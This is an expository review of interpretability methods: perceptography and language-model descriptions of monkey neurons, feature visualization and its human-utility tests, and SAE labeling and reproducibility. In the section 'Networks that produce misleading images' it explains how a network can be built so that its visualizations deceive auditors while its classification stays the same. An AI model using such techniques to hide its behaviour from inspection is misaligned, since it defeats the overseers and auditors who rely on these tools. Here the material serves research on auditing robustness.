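### Asking the monkey what stimulation looks like

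None of these recordings can show that the cells' activity affects what a monkey sees. A neuron might fire in response to faces without helping the monkey perceive them. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activity directly.

In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues did this with optogenetics, which uses light to activate neurons. They injected a virus into the central IT cortex of two monkeys to make neurons there light-sensitive, then placed an array of small lights over the area. One light could activate about a cubic millimeter of cortex.

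On each trial, the monkey looked at a picture for one second. In the middle of that second, the picture changed for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. On a random half of the trials, the light came on during the change. The monkey then looked up or down to report whether it had been stimulated, and received a reward only for a correct answer.

At first, both monkeys often mistook a change in the picture for stimulation. Their rate of false alarms (reports of stimulation on trials without any) rose from 8% to 39% in one monkey and from 5% to 38% in the other. Within a day they learned to ignore most of the changes. The confusion suggests that stimulation made the picture appear to change, although the group conceded that at this stage the monkeys might have been noticing a sudden nonvisual event.

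The researchers then looked for image changes that the monkeys still confused with stimulation. They used BigGAN to make 400 to 1,000 altered versions of each starting picture, kept those that caused the most false alarms, and varied them again. The search ended when a family of related images produced false alarms on at least 60% of trials over at least 12 presentations. They called the highest-scoring image in the family a perceptogram. Unoptimized changes produced false alarms on about 3% to 6% of trials.

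Luck alone is very unlikely to produce such a result. If an image's true rate of false alarms were 5%, the chance of at least 8 in 12 presentations would be about 1 in 60 million. The 60% rate may be somewhat too high, for the same reason that the best firing rate in an evolution is too high. An image with a true rate of 40% would still produce at least 8 false alarms in 12 presentations about 6% of the time.

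Larger changes to the picture didn't always cause more false alarms, so the monkeys weren't just responding to anything conspicuous. The search also avoided images that made the monkeys miss real stimulation, because such misses would have suggested that the task had become harder in general.

While an evolution starts with an image and measures the neurons' response, perceptography starts with activity in the neurons and finds an image that the monkey reports in the same way as that activity. Unlike firing rates alone, its results are evidence that activity at this spot changes the monkey's visual experience, and they give a rough picture of the change.

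A perceptogram is therefore not a preferred stimulus. The light array can't record neural activity, so nobody knows whether perceptograms excite the neurons that the light had activated. The perceived effect of stimulation also depended heavily on the picture the monkey was viewing, as well as on the light's position and strength. A label for the spot, such as "adds a face", would be misleading unless it held across many starting pictures. The light also activates many cells at once, in a way that natural vision probably never does, so the results don't show what any one cell contributes.

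### Describing neurons in words

Researchers have also begun to automate the step from images to a verbal description, as others have done for AI features. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Vedang Lad and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, describe 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They used digital twins from the same research program as Karantzas and Franke's work, and proceeded as follows:

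1. The twin predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the group took the 15 highest and the 15 lowest.
2. The language model wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. It then worked only from the captions to write a description of what excites the neuron and, where possible, what suppresses it.
3. The model turned each description into 15 prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0.
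4. The group rotated each new image through a full circle, shifted it slightly and made it up to 10% larger or smaller. The twin predicted the response to every version, and the group kept the best one.

The last step compensates for a weakness of language models, which can often name a feature but are poor at specifying its position or angle. As a control, the group applied the same transformations to random photographs. The table shows the share of neurons that passed each threshold, with percentiles based on the predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

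| Area and goal | Threshold | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excite | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excite | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

For V1, the model described edges, orientations and fine or coarse patterns without being told what V1 neurons prefer. These descriptions agree with decades of recordings, which is a useful check on the method. Suppression in V1 was harder to describe, perhaps because many patterns can suppress a V1 neuron and one description covers only some of them.

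The percentages are less decisive than they look because they are based on the digital twin's predictions, not on recorded neural responses to the new images. The twin's predictions were also used to select the photographs that led to the descriptions, so an error in the twin could affect both steps. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin's core were all trained on data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, which the group acknowledges may inflate the agreement. The group had already excluded the 48% of V4 neurons whose responses the twin predicted poorly.

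Keeping the best of many images also makes a high score easier to reach. By chance, the best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons, even without any transformations:

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

The control's 8.8% is far below that, so the random photographs apparently didn't get the same benefit from choosing the best of many. This difference may explain part of the gap between 96.1% and 8.8%, but probably not all of it, because the generated images already tended to draw extreme predicted responses before they were transformed. A fairer control would start with 15 random photographs per neuron, transform them in the same way and keep the best.

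The 95th percentile is also a fairly low threshold for testing a description of the images that activate a neuron most strongly. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it, while the description was based on the top 15. The group points out that new images can pass the threshold without activating the neuron as strongly as the originals.

Even if recordings from monkeys confirmed every prediction, they would show only that the description is sufficient (images made to fit it excite the neuron), not that it is exclusive (other images don't). Suppose a neuron responds strongly to any dark spot on a light background, and the model describes it as preferring "a glossy, dark eye surrounded by fur". Every image of such an eye would excite the neuron, so the description would pass this test. But if only 3,000 of the 60,000 photographs that strongly excite the neuron fit the description,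 it would miss 95% of them.

The label "face" would pass the same test for a typical face cell, because pictures of faces excite it. Bardon's evolved images show the problem with the label because they excite the cell without fitting the description. Lad's group deliberately avoided this label by telling the model to describe concrete visual properties, such as a dark sphere with a bright highlight rather than "an eye". Their descriptions are therefore hypotheses about visual features, even though the group calls them "semantic".

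Two further tests would show how much of a description is needed to account for a neuron's response. An experimenter could change one property at a time, for example by making the eye matte or replacing the fur with plain gray, and check whether the response falls. The experimenter could also choose photographs that span the neuron's whole range of responses, have people or a model predict from the description alone which ones excite it, and compare the predictions with recorded firing. A description that is too narrow would fail this second test because it would miss many of the photographs that make the neuron fire.

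## Synthesized images for units in artificial vision networks

Researchers can compute exact activations and gradients in an artificial vision network, which they cannot do in the monkey experiments. Even so, the images they synthesize have often been poor guides to how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

### Gradients and priors

Each step of feature visualization moves the image a little way up the gradient:

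$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search may stop at a local maximum.

With no other guidance, the result usually looks like noise. Its fine patterns activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, link these patterns to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that mislead a network. Researchers therefore often subtract a penalty $R(x)$, called a regularizer, for images that look unnatural:

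$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that $x^{*}$ is also the most probable image under the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor is a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible that doesn't depend on the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 12 for fine stripes and 10 for coarse ones, and a penalty on fine detail is 8 for the fine stripes and 2 for the coarse ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores (activation minus $\lambda$ times the penalty) are 8 and 9, so the search returns coarse stripes even though the unit responds more to fine ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 11.2 and 9.8, and the search returns fine stripes.

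Researchers have tried several kinds of prior:

| Prior | How it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalize differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step | Removes real edges too |
| Random transformations | Shift, rotate or rescale the image during the search | Removes patterns that work only in one exact position |
| Fourier parametrization | Build the image from waves and boost the coarse ones | Favors coarse patterns |
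| Trained generator | Search over latent codes instead of pixels | Adds content learned from the training images |

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined the second and third in 2017, and their method became the usual standard of comparison. Nguyen and colleagues had used a trained generator in 2016, an approach that Ponce's group later applied to monkeys. Fel and colleagues reject generators because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's. They consider the simpler priors faithful to the network, but the stripe example shows that a simple penalty can also change the result, although its influence is easier to work out than that of a generator trained on a million photographs.

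### Images that look more natural

Olah's method works poorly on newer networks. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, the images had far more fine detail than photographs. Their method, MACO, describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases, which matter more than magnitudes when people recognize objects. Karantzas and colleagues put a similar constraint on their synthesized images for V4.

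To test the images, Fel's group made 500 per network, each for a different object category, and showed them to six other networks. Of the images made for one transformer, the other networks recognized the intended category in 64% to 96% of MACO's, compared with 25% to 61% of those from Olah's method. Like the evaluator models for digital twins, this test detects images that depend on the quirks of one network, but it can't detect quirks that all the networks share.

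A natural-looking image may activate a unit far below its true maximum. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. Without these two steps, the activation rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images were less like photographs of the category. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to look unnatural to be informative, for example to reveal a spurious cue.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches reference images instead of maximizing activation. It uses references such as the photograph patches most relevant to a unit, and makes a new image that produces a similar distribution of activations in selected layers. It also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, because grass may appear in most pictures of birds without affecting a unit that detects beaks. The resulting images are less repetitive and easier to interpret. But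 because they are made to resemble the reference photographs, they are unlikely to reveal a preference for something those photographs lack.

Zhou and colleagues instead look for a whole distribution of images $q$. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$ while keeping the average activation above a chosen level. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

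If $\beta = 1$ and one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other image increases by a factor of about 7.4. The group approximates $p$ with a diffusion model and draws several images, which can show more of the range of images a unit responds to than the single image that activates it most.

They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people and two AI models, who didn't know which method had made the images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for this method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text. All three methods produced similar activations. But a diffusion model that draws clear objects could score well on this scale even if the objects were irrelevant to the feature. The raters also didn't have to predict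 the feature's response to a new image.

In another experiment, the group guided images by both a feature's activation and the images' match to a fixed text prompt. As the match rose from 4 to 41, the content of the images changed greatly, but activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Similar responses therefore don't imply similar images, as was also the case with DeePSim and BigGAN at one monkey site.

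The starting image can also act as a prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualization to features inside diffusion models. Its search starts from an image made by steering the model with the feature, so some of the final content may come from that image.

### Whether the images help people predict

If an image explains a unit, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the unit's response to other images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this gain explanation utility:

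$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well example images help people predict what activates a unit in Inception V1, trained on ImageNet. In the main version of the task, people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. The example images were either photographs or images made with Olah's method.

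The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested a more causal kind of understanding. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. The 323 paid online participants and two experts had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

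| Experiment | Natural examples | Synthetic examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Same task, 23 other people | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Same people, one example image per unit | 73% | 64% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

In the first task, synthetic images had a utility of about 0.3 and natural images about 0.4. When participants answered correctly, they were on average 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. Experts did no better than non-experts, and participants did only slightly better on units picked for their clear visualizations than on randomly chosen units. Borowski's group had included the natural images as a simple baseline and hadn't expected them to be more helpful than the synthetic ones.

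One objection is that natural examples have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That is a good reply for most practical purposes, but it doesn't explain why the natural examples help. If all nine examples show dogs and one of the two test images shows a dog, a person can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the grass.

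The covered photographs remove most of this shortcut, because both copies show the same scene. Natural examples lost their advantage in that test, which suggests that the advantage came partly from recognizing the kind of scene. Synthetic images didn't help more than photographs either, although supporters of the method expected them to isolate the feature that causes the response. The utility of synthetic images was only 0.07. Combining both kinds of image, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, worked no better.

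Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored about 80% with natural examples for every network, and they scored lower with synthetic examples for every network whose units the researchers could visualize. Larger networks and more training data didn't make units easier to predict.

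The scores fell sharply when the test became slightly harder. In the easy version, people saw one test photograph from among those that activated the unit most and one from among those that activated it least. For two networks, the researchers instead used less extreme photographs at both ends, with the high ones taken from around the 99th percentile. With synthetic examples, people then did little better than guessing. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit unusually strongly, although in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 would rank above it. The activations had one smooth peak with a long tail, so there was no sign that the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate mode of the unit's behavior.

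Gondur's volunteers had similar trouble with model neurons in V4 after studying only the most activating images, but Zimmermann's participants had also seen the least activating ones. Showing people both kinds of images helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they can predict intermediate responses.

### Measurements since 2023

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with the covered-photograph task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that each person judged units for 19 object categories in each of three networks, using grids of four synthesized images. MACO's images significantly improved people's choices compared with Olah's. Choices made with Olah's images didn't differ significantly from those made with no images. Units in the vision transformer were the hardest to predict.

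MACO therefore helps people more than the older method does. But the study had no group that saw natural examples, so it doesn't show that MACO helps as much as they do. The study also used only output units, which the network's training had already assigned to known categories. Units in the middle of a network, which researchers most need help to understand, may be harder to interpret.

Experiments on people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1) would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that they also validated the score with a new experiment on people. The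 group notes that researchers can optimize whatever they can measure at scale. If researchers train a network to raise the score, they should test people again, because the training could exploit errors in the score just as a search for an MEI exploits errors in a digital twin.

### Networks that produce misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations almost completely without changing how it classifies photographs. Their first method adds a small circuit to Inception V1. To make a feather unit look like a donut unit:

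1. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from the images that appear during feature visualization. It was right 99.49% of the time.
2. They built a new output unit with one input from the original feather unit and another from the original donut unit.
3. The classifier switches off the donut input for photographs and the feather input for synthetic images.

The new unit responds to photographs of feathers, but feature visualization produces an image of a donut. The group made this change to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the donut with any other picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

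Their second method needs no classifier. They added a component to each of the 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50. The component stays at zero unless the activation exceeds any level that photographs produce. Synthesized images usually go well past that level, as they did for the goldfish unit. Above it, the component controls the gradient and can lead the search to any target. With these components added, all 512 units had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change.

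The researchers designed the deception in these examples, and they don't expect most networks to contain one. But a company could use such a deception to hide a network's behavior from an outside auditor who relies on a fixed visualization method. Looking at photographs would expose the feather unit, because the ones that activate it most would show feathers. However, Geirhos and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues in which natural top examples could also be manipulated. An auditor therefore has to test many inputs across the unit's range, including some that the network's owner couldn't have anticipated.

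The second method also illustrates a problem that can arise without any attempt to deceive. A unit's behavior above its natural range may be largely unrelated to its behavior within that range. The same could be true of a neuron that fires more to its evolved picture than to any photograph.

### Comparing paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary, unaltered Inception V1. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations that two images produce, then put it on a scale with two reference points:

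$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic, same category}} - \rho_{\text{different categories}}}{\rho_{\text{same category}} - \rho_{\text{different categories}}}$$

The numerator's first term compares a visualization with photographs of its category, and the other terms compare photographs with one another. For a visualization of the cat category, a score of 1 means that it is as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of airplanes or pizza are.

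The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the search had optimized the visualization to activate the "cat" unit at the end of the network. Similar activations in the late layers also don't prove that the earlier steps were the same.

The group concluded that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. The evidence is strong in the middle layers, where Olah's own account describes units that respond to textures, patterns and parts of objects. However, the test covered only output units, one network and one visualization method. The images' unusual style might also lower the scores, even if they contained the right parts of a cat. Researchers could check this by restyling photographs of cats to look like the visualizations, much like Bardon's stylized images, and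 running the same comparison. If those also scored near 0, the style would be enough to explain the result.

### What the two extremes can't determine

Even a perfect search would leave a unit's responses to other images uncertain. Suppose a visualization gives the exact images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both activation values. Someone who always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting activations from this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, some network with the same two images and values makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some input.

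The problem remains even for very simple functions. Take two units that each add up the brightness of two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

$$s_1 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 \qquad s_2 = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Two units can both have their minimum activation of 0 when all the pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when all are white, yet if only the first pixel is white, one unit's activation can be 0.9 and the other's 0.1. The images at the two extremes show the sign of each weight but not its size, so a person who sees only those images can't tell whether the activation for another image is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

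These results concern worst-case guarantees. In Borowski's first experiment, people who saw synthetic images were right 82% of the time, because real units and photographs are much more regular than the theorems assume. The argument also applies to the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most and least, since they too show only the ends of its range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining feature visualization with other methods and using it to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

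### Two generators, in networks and in monkeys

Wang and Ponce compared DeePSim and BigGAN on artificial units with receptive fields at the center of the image, running ten searches per unit with each generator. DeePSim outperformed BigGAN in every layer, including the final one, whether they used an evolutionary search or followed the gradient. Its advantage therefore didn't depend on the evolutionary optimizer, though nobody can check this directly in monkeys.

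The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest *t* statistic in any layer was 24.7, apparently from 500 pairs of results. Even if those pairs were ten runs for each of 50 units, and the repeats added no new information, the statistic would be about 7.8.

In one network, the gap between the generators was smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones. The visual cortex has a similar trend from V1 to posterior IT, where the two generators ended with about the same firing rates. But the gap never closed in the artificial networks. Wang and Ponce conclude that current networks don't capture the flexibility of IT.

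Noise may contribute to the difference, along with the networks' bias toward texture. Variability in a neuron's responses may hinder DeePSim's searches, which took longer than BigGAN's in posterior IT. But DeePSim still outperformed BigGAN in V4, where neurons are also noisy, so noise could explain the difference only if it mattered more in IT. Repeating the test on artificial units with random spike counts would help settle this.

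An experimenter who had tested only artificial units would have wrongly expected DeePSim to win in IT, and one who had tested only IT would have wrongly expected a tie in the final layer of a classifier. Practical settings, such as BigGAN's step size, transferred better. Artificial units are therefore useful for testing whether a search works, but a result about what they respond to has to be tested again in neurons, and vice versa.

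### Checks in the two fields

Each field has developed checks that the other lacks or can run only in a limited form:

| Check | Artificial vision networks | Monkey visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient | Exact | Only through a fitted model |
| Find the best natural examples | Search a whole dataset | Show up to a few thousand photographs, or screen more with a model |
| Ask people to predict responses | Large experiments with real activations | Experiments with model neurons |
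| Compare paths through earlier stages | Every unit in every layer | A small sample of sites |
| Build a target that misleads on purpose | Possible | Impossible in a real neuron |
| Separate style from preference | No standard control | Stylized images |
| Compare with images made for other targets | Easy, but not routine | Used in several experiments |

The prior matters more when a search uses exact gradients, because the search can then leave the range of natural images very quickly, and only the prior stops it. An evolutionary search with DeePSim is limited to images that DeePSim can generate.

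Computer vision researchers have mostly dealt with the prior by designing better priors. Neuroscientists had to use the generators available and measure what those generators added to the images, which is why stylized images and images evolved for other neurons came from their experiments. In an artificial network, comparing a unit's image with images made for other units would take little compute.

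Neuroscientists can't run the full path comparison, because it requires recording nearly every cell in the earlier areas. They could run a partial version by recording from an array in V4 while showing pictures evolved for an IT site, along with photographs that make the same site fire equally strongly. If the two sets of images produced unrelated patterns in V4, the IT site would be responding to them for at least partly different reasons.

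## Preferred inputs for sparse features and language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every unit or SAE feature has an activation at each token. Preferred text is hard to synthesize, so researchers usually search a corpus, a large collection of existing text, for the passages that activate a feature most.

In work on language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Anthropic (2023) argued that these neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding and used SAE features instead. Several research groups revisited that claim in 2026.

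### From top passages to a scored label

An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers have automated the work:

1. They run a corpus through the model and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. They collect the passages with the highest activations and mark the tokens responsible.
3. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short label, such as "adverbs that express frequency".
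4. A judging model sees only the label and predicts how the feature responds to other passages. The researchers compare its predictions with the real activations.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the three usual ways to score a label:

| Score | Task for the judging model |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token; the score depends on the correlation with the real values |
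| Detection | Pick out the passages that contain an activating token |
| Fuzzing | Look at passages with some tokens highlighted and pick out those with the right tokens highlighted |

In this procedure, the stimulus space $S$ is the corpus. If a language model generates the test passages, $S$ is the text that model tends to produce, and the model's biases can affect the result just as DeePSim's biases affect an evolved picture. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{56}$ strings of 12 tokens, so even the largest corpus contains almost none of them.

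### Labels that change with the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the corpus. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the group called each position in the list a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and read the ones that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, three of the corpora gave three different answers:

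| Corpus | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the group had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 neurons. The samples were small, with 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but if random directions produce patterns about as often as neurons do, a clear pattern in ten sentences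 is very weak evidence that a neuron represents that pattern.

The group's main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, and that different corpora occupy different regions of the space these lists define. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a country might all come from one village and share a building style. Lists from four countries would show different styles, none of them related to being north.

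Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers counted how often common tokens appeared as a neuron's activation rose. In any one corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, but chance alone would produce this for about one pair in 100 million. The researchers advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

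A varied corpus makes a neuron's top passages less likely to mislead a reader, but it doesn't remove the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and the passages that most activated each neuron came from at least two of them. Those passages could still give a wrong impression of a neuron that peaks only in one kind of text.

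### Synthesizing text

Synthesized text can go beyond the corpus, but gradients are less helpful for text than for images. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text can only be changed by swapping whole tokens, which is a large change, so the gradient only suggests which swaps are worth trying. Researchers can instead adjust the numbers that represent each token and then round to the nearest real token, but the rounding may remove most of the activation.

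Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, combined gradients with an evolutionary search. They scored each prompt $t$ by

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy, which measures how improbable each token is under a language model, given the tokens before it. The penalty favors fluent text, much as a regularizer favors natural-looking images. Stretches of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

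The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and uses eight values of $\lambda$. For each position in a prompt, the program uses the gradient to choose 512 candidate replacement tokens. It then makes 32 copies of each prompt, swaps one token in each copy, measures the real scores and keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$. It repeats this 300 times, testing 76,800 prompts in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

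One neuron in Pythia-12B responded strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search for prompts that activate it also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations that a corpus would rarely contain, such as "ie example, if". At a cross-entropy of about 4, synthesized prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

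The search was unreliable, however. Over 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron was the same in every run, so the search caused the spread. A researcher who ran the search only once could have reported a maximum less than a quarter as high as the best one. A search that swaps one token at a time often gets stuck. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one usually produces nonsense, even when changing both would raise the activation.

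The label "phrases that introduce examples" was also accurate only for high activations. Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained such a phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5.

Synthesized text loses some or all of its advantage over corpus text when it has to be fluent. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that activated 50 random directions in each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, synthesized prompts produced the highest activations. When they limited cross-entropy to 6, passages found by scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile produced slightly higher activations than synthesized prompts. Synthesis is therefore most useful for finding inputs that ordinary text lacks, such as those an attacker might try.

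Language models can now write such text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to describe neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Text written from these descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. As with the verbal descriptions of monkey neurons, this is evidence that input fitting the description activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other input does too.

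### Features that fail to recur

When two evolutions at one electrode site end with different pictures, the experimenter can test both pictures again at the same site, which existed before the search began. An SAE feature exists only because someone trained an SAE, and training another SAE may not produce the same feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which is its $d_j$ in the reconstruction. They used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs so that their average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder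 directions led to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both.

By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The cutoff of 0.7 is arbitrary, but the similarities formed a high group and a low group, so a slightly different cutoff probably wouldn't change these results much.

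The fraction of features that SAEs shared fell with SAE size and rose with longer training. SAEs of an older type, which penalize the total activation, shared more of their features than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features at each token. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs of the older type.

A feature found in only one of the SAEs could still have an accurate label. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated, and the cosine between them was 0.10. Features found in both SAEs had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't show that another SAE would contain the feature.

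Such a feature isn't necessarily false. One SAE might have a single feature for the names of months, while another has separate features for months in dates and months in the names of historical events. Both could reconstruct the model's activations well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

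The other features in an SAE can also change a feature's selectivity. In a TopK SAE, a feature may be inactive at a token only because $k$ other features were more active there. If a researcher copied that feature into an SAE with different features, its top passages could change even though its weights had not.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known features. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

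Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the features that fired most often also recurred with every seed. Training may find common features more easily, so recurrence doesn't prove that an SAE has found everything important. A rare feature might matter a great deal for safety and still appear with only one seed in nine.

More data may not solve the problem. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the phrase "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

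### Labels for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a good label score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. To get models that had learned nothing, they took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models, and labeled 100 features from each SAE.

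The fuzzing scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially in the larger models. As a control, the group gave the trained model a new random list of numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning. Scores for this control were close to chance, so the judging model wasn't giving every label a high score.

Many of the random networks' features responded to only one token or a few, which helps explain these results. A random network still turns the same token into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "the", and "the word 'the'" is a correct label for it. The score measures whether a label fits the activations, so it should not be treated as evidence of learning.

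Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the two kinds of network. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that comes from token $i$ in its top passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. The rise fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, because a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one that responds equally to eight words about the law.

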